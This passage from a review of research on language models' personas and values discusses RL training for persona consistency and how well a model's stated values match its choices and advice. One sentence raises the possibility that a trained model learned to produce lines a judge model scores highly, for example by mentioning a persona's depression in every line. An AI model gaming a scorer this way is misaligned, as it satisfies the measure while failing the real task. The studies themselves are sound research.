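Developers can also train a model to stay in role. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, did this for three roles: a student, a patient in therapy and a partner in casual conversation. They began by measuring three kinds of consistency in conversations of 10 to 60 turns:

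- whether each line fits the persona in the prompt
- whether each line fits what the character said earlier
- whether the conversation so far implies the same answers to questions about the persona as the prompt does

One measure isn't enough, because a model can stay consistent with itself without fitting the requested persona. In casual conversation, Llama-8B scored 0.99 out of 1 for agreeing with its earlier lines but only 0.62 for fitting the persona. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift by repeating the same questions at set turns and comparing the answers with those given at the start. A model that portrayed the character wrongly from the start could pass that test too.

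Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B. The model held whole conversations, a judge model scored how well each line fitted the persona, and training made high-scoring lines more likely. Consistency with the persona rose by 58.5 per cent in casual conversation, 20.6 per cent for students and 37.6 per cent for patients, and it stayed high in longer conversations. If the baseline in casual conversation was the earlier score of 0.62, the trained model reached about 0.98.

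The researchers used a judge model both for training and for the main test, so the model may partly have learned to produce responses that such a judge scores highly. For example, a model playing a depressed patient could avoid contradicting the persona by mentioning his depression in every line, but this would sound unnatural. Human ratings of ten conversations also supported the improvement, so training on the judge's scores is less likely to explain all of it.

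Abdulhai and colleagues also warn that their method may penalise reasonable changes, since real people change their minds and patients sometimes recover. If the profile describes values, the judge would have to distinguish a change of priorities from a change of circumstances. For example, if the start-up offers Mara a permanent contract, a security-minded adviser can tell her to take the job without becoming less cautious.

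## Do a model's own stated values match its choices?

In most published tests, the values a model reports when it isn't asked to play a role poorly predict what it chooses or writes. But in the one study that gave people and models the same test, people's reports matched their choices only slightly better than models' did. The size of the mismatch depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions and score the answers.

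Whether a model follows its own values is a different question from whether it can express someone else's. A model might write convincingly as Victor on request but never favour power without being asked, or it might choose exactly as its stated values predict but be unable to portray anyone else. The tests below therefore measure a model's default profile in two ways, comparing its stated values, which it reports when asked, with its enacted values, which appear in its choices or replies.

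### Ten models and 47 people

Huang and colleagues also used ValAct-15K for this comparison. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, filled in the PVQ-40 as themselves and then answered the four-option items, this time with no target value in the instructions. The researchers also paid 55 Americans to fill in the PVQ-40 and answer about 110 of the same items, and kept the results of the 47 who passed the attention checks.

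The choices also produce a profile:

choice score for a value = share of all choices that went to that value − 10 per cent

A model that picks the security action in 14 per cent of the items scores +4 on security. Huang and colleagues then calculated how strongly the profiles correlate:

| Profiles compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Any two models' choices | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Models' average choices and people's average choices | 0.99 |
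| Models' average PVQ-40 scores and people's | 0.91 |
| Models' PVQ-40 scores and models' choices | 0.32 |
| People's PVQ-40 scores and people's choices | 0.41 |

They interpret the last two rows as a gap between knowing and acting that models share with people. However, each of these correlations comes from only ten pairs of numbers, one for each value. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation *r* to a scale on which errors are roughly symmetrical:

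*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)) = 0.33 for *r* = 0.32

margin = 1.96 / √(10 − 3) = 0.74

The 95 per cent interval for *z* is −0.41 to 1.07, which corresponds to a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.79. So the models' stated and enacted values could be strongly related or not related at all. The interval for people is about −0.30 to 0.83, so the gap between the models' 0.32 and people's 0.41 is almost no evidence of a real difference. Both intervals are rough, because the formula assumes that the ten values are independent. Testing ten models instead of one hardly helps, because their choices were almost identical.

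Huang and colleagues attribute the similarity between models to training that aligns them with human preferences, but people made the same choices on average without such training. A simpler explanation for much of the similarity is that some of the actions are better advice than others. In the dispute about the bouncy castle, a meeting to clarify the agreement would suit almost any parent, while an appeal to family traditions would suit few. If so, the choice scores partly measure how easily each value translates into sensible advice.

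The PVQ-40 also has the model describe itself, while ValAct-15K has it choose what to do about one stranger's problem. A model that rates independence highly for itself could reasonably advise Mara to keep her permanent post.

Individual people varied far more than the models, with correlations between pairs of participants ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the variation in their choices is noise, because a person answered about 110 items and most models answered 15,000, each in five wordings. If someone chooses a value 10 per cent of the time in the long run, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points after 110 answers and 0.2 after 15,000. People were also inconsistent, giving the same answer in 69.4 per cent of cases when an item appeared a second time with its options in a different order. But their PVQ-40 profiles varied widely as well, so much of the difference between individuals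 is probably real.

The human figure of 0.41 describes the group's average profile. It doesn't show whether the more cautious participants chose the more cautious actions. To find out, a researcher would correlate participants' scores on each value with how often they chose actions that reflect it.

### Agreeing with a value and acting on it

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked about values and actions in the same setting. Their framework, ValueActionLens, combines 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 settings, such as work in India or religion in the United States. For each setting, it covers 56 narrower values from Schwartz's research, including loyalty, social power and choosing one's own goals.

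The model first states how far it agrees with a value in a given setting. In a separate task, it chooses between two prepared actions, one that expresses the value and one that goes against it. The 132 settings and 56 values give 7,392 comparisons for each model and 14,784 actions in total. The researchers averaged the answers over eight wordings of each task and reduced them to "agree" or "disagree".

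Their main measure is F1, which here focuses on disagreement:

F1 = 2 × (both disagree) / (2 × (both disagree) + mismatches)

GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 score, 0.564, and GPT-3.5-turbo the lowest, 0.179. Shen, Clark and Mitra describe the gaps between stated values and actions as alarming. But the two matched in 81 to 86 per cent of cases for all seven models. F1 is much lower because it doesn't count any case where the model agreed with a value and acted on it, which was the usual result. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance and estimate that random answers would score about 0.3.

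Working back from GPT-4o-mini's F1 and its published mismatches gives approximate counts for all four outcomes:

| | Chose the action for the value | Chose the action against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the value | 5,508 | 415 |
| Disagreed with the value | 729 | 740 |

GPT-4o-mini's choices match its stated values about 85 per cent of the time. About 71 per cent would match even if the two were unrelated, because both usually favour the value. GPT-4o-mini therefore achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance, and GPT-3.5-turbo only about a seventh. GPT-3.5-turbo disagreed with a value and then chose the action that expressed it in 1,385 cases, but agreed with a value and then chose the action against it in only 36. It seems to have picked the action in favour of the value almost regardless of its stated position.

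Some mismatches are clearer contradictions than others. In one, a model disagreed with social power in German politics but chose to dominate debates and interrupt other people. In another, a model disagreed with social power at work in India but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. The second contradiction is less clear because a manager who dislikes power over others still has to do most of those things.

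### From stated values to written advice

Choosing between two actions is still very different from writing an ordinary reply. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* compares a model's stated values with its free-text replies, using 4,941 requests for advice that don't name any values. For each request, the model first rates whether advice to that user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of Schwartz's ten values. It then writes a reply, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning.

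One judge model identifies which values are present in the reply, and another classifies whether the reply encourages or discourages them. On 240 examples, the judges' agreement with human labels had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers calculated F1 separately for "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage", then averaged the three. The results below come from the same 500 requests:

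| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning widened the gap for three models and narrowed it for Gemini-3-Flash. All four changes were statistically significant but small, at 0.02 to 0.045. The models reasoned in a format the researchers imposed, so models trained to reason in their own way might behave differently.

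The low scores are partly due to how they are calculated. GPT-4o's stated position is almost always that advice should encourage benevolence, yet its benevolence score was close to the random baseline. To see how this can happen, suppose a model's stated position is to encourage benevolence in 98 of 100 cases, stay neutral in one and discourage it in one. Its replies encourage benevolence in 88 of the 98 cases and are neutral in the other ten, and they also encourage it in the two cases where they should not. The replies match the stated position 88 per cent of the time, but the F1 scores for encouraging, staying neutral and discouraging are 0.94, 0 and 0, which average 0.31.

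Omissions also count as mismatches because the scoring treats an absent value as neutral. Asked about Mara, a model might say that good advice would encourage security, achievement and benevolence, then write two sentences about the contract that express only one of these values. This reply has two mismatches, even though it contradicts none of the stated values. On the full set of requests, GPT-4o's immediate replies differed from its stated values by an average of 3.4 steps per reply across the ten values, where moving from "encourage" to "neutral" is one step.

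Similarly, a model can have a good reason to leave a value out of its reply after mentioning it in its reasoning. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning without expressing them in its advice. When it mentioned security or universalism, it was more likely to express them in the advice too. One proposed explanation is that later training favours socially acceptable answers, but deliberation also normally involves considering some things and then setting them aside.

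An attempt to correct the replies gives the most useful evidence on whether the mismatch reflects GPT-4o's default behaviour or a lack of ability. A system of several models compared GPT-4o's reply with its stated values, listed what was missing or exaggerated, and rewrote the reply. After two rounds, the score rose from 0.451 to 0.577. Revising just the reasoning raised it only from 0.432 to 0.444. The same judges guided the rewriting and scored the result, which could have inflated the gain, but people who didn't know which replies were rewritten also preferred the rewritten ones about two-thirds of the time, excluding ties. GPT-4o could evidently give advice closer to its stated values once it had a list of corrections, so a lack of ability doesn't explain all of the original mismatch.

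### A choice and ten arguments

The length of an answer can also change which values a model appears to hold. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave five families of small models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose their health status. The models gave short answers by choosing one of two actions, and long answers by writing 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values they preferred.

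To score the choices, Nair and Wang borrowed a method for rating players in team games. If the model decides that Emma should disclose her status, the team of honesty, courage and compassion beats the team of privacy and independence. Every value starts with a rating of 25, and the ratings move as teams win and lose. For the arguments, GPT-4o labelled the values in each one, and the score depended on how early a value first appeared:

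preference = − average of (position of the first argument with the value / number of arguments)

If security first appears in the first of five arguments in one answer and the third of five in another, its preference score is −(0.2 + 0.6)/2 = −0.4. A score closer to zero means a stronger preference.

The preferences in models' short answers correlated only weakly with those in their long answers. Training on human preferences or instructions improved the match modestly. The preferences in long answers also varied with the number of arguments, although answers with 10 and 20 arguments were more alike, especially on the everyday dilemmas. The models were less consistent on public issues such as crime and technology.

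Some of this disagreement must come from noise. Nair and Wang scored 301 values, so rarer ones rest on few dilemmas, and a value that often shares a team with honesty will rise or fall with it. If repeated measurements of the short answers correlate at *r*₁ and those of the long answers at *r*₂, the highest correlation we can expect between short and long is:

maximum = √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

For example, if the two formats had reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the correlation between them could be at most 0.63, even if the model had exactly the same preferences in both. Nair and Wang had each model repeat its long answers ten times, and Olmo-7B's answers were inconsistent across the repeats. Its weak match between short and long answers is therefore no evidence that its preferences differ between the formats. The study tested only models with 10 billion parameters or fewer, so it provides little evidence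 about the large models that most people use.

### Changing how researchers ask

Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, tested whether the same question about values gets the same answer when only the format changes. They put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to open models with up to 72 billion parameters and identified each answer in three ways:

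- from the probability of each option's letter
- from the probability of the whole answer, such as "A. Very important"
- from the text the model wrote in ten attempts

The researchers then changed the style of the prompt, reversed the labels or replaced the letters with numbers. Each of the three methods gave different answers after some of these changes. Measuring the probability of the whole answer usually gave the most consistent results, and larger models were more consistent with every method. The choice of token could matter even more than the wording. Some models treat "A" with a space before it as a different token from "A" without one, and reading the probability of the wrong token could change more than half of the answers.

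The researchers also had models rate actions in everyday situations. In one, a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in, and the actions are to prepare a room or to look for a nearby care home. The correlations between stated values and these ratings were mostly only 0.1 to 0.3, and some smaller models showed no relationship or a negative one. The choice of actions may partly explain these weak results, since someone who puts family first could sincerely prefer the care home.

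The effect of the method is clearest when researchers change it but keep the models and dilemmas the same. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (not the household-task study of the same title described earlier). They had each model compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs to get its stated ranking. They then ranked the values by the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas and correlated the two rankings.

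| Answers available | Result |
|---|---|
| Must choose in both tasks | Correlations vary widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" about values, but must choose in dilemmas | Correlations rise for most models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" in both tasks | Many correlations near zero or negative |

The jump from 0.2 to 0.7 can't come from different choices in the dilemmas, because the model had to choose there in both cases. When a model must rank two values it has no clear preference between, its answer adds noise. Allowing "equal" or "depends" removes these forced answers, but it also leaves less evidence, since the models used one of those two options in at least 48 per cent of the abstract comparisons. In the dilemmas, some models declined to choose so often that almost nothing remained to rank.

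The researchers then put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and Claude models consistently did worse. A list of 16 values may be too much to apply at once. In earlier work that Mahajan and colleagues cite, similar instructions improved agreement by about 23 per cent with three values but only 4 per cent with six.

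### Unstable values or different measurements?

Small models, such as Olmo-7B, often change their answers when the same test is repeated, as they would if they had no stable values. The larger models in ValAct-15K answer more consistently. Across five wordings, the standard deviation of their choice scores averaged only 2.5 per cent of the mean, and their PVQ-40 profiles in English and Chinese correlated at 0.95 or higher. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain why their questionnaire answers disagree with their choices.

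Alternatively, each instrument may measure something stable but different. A questionnaire may capture how a model describes itself, and a dilemma may capture the advice it tends to give. This explains the evidence from large models better, particularly the rise from 0.2 to 0.7 when only the question about stated values changed. It also fits the human results, since a correlation of 0.41 does not show that the 47 participants had no values. Psychologists have long known that people describe themselves favourably and that circumstances affect what they do.

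But a model could give stable answers without having stable values. If it always picked the most conventional advice, its answers to ValAct-15K would be repeatable, whatever its stated values. The frequent use of "depends" may also mean that some models have no fixed order of priorities, though a thoughtful person might give the same answer.

A model can also have a stable value profile even if its values don't relate to its actions as people's do. Chen, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, gave models questionnaires about privacy, helping others and sharing personal data, all in one session. They checked whether attitudes to privacy and helping predicted willingness to share data in the direction expected of people. Each model had its own stable profile, but the models differed greatly in how well their attitudes predicted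 their answers about sharing.

A test that separates the two explanations would ask about values and choices in the same situations, and ask each question many times. For Mara's question, the model would say how much security should count for someone in her position, then advise her in a separate conversation. If both answers stayed the same across repetitions but still conflicted with each other, noise could not be the cause. People would need to take the same test, with enough repeated questions to show how often they answer the same question differently.
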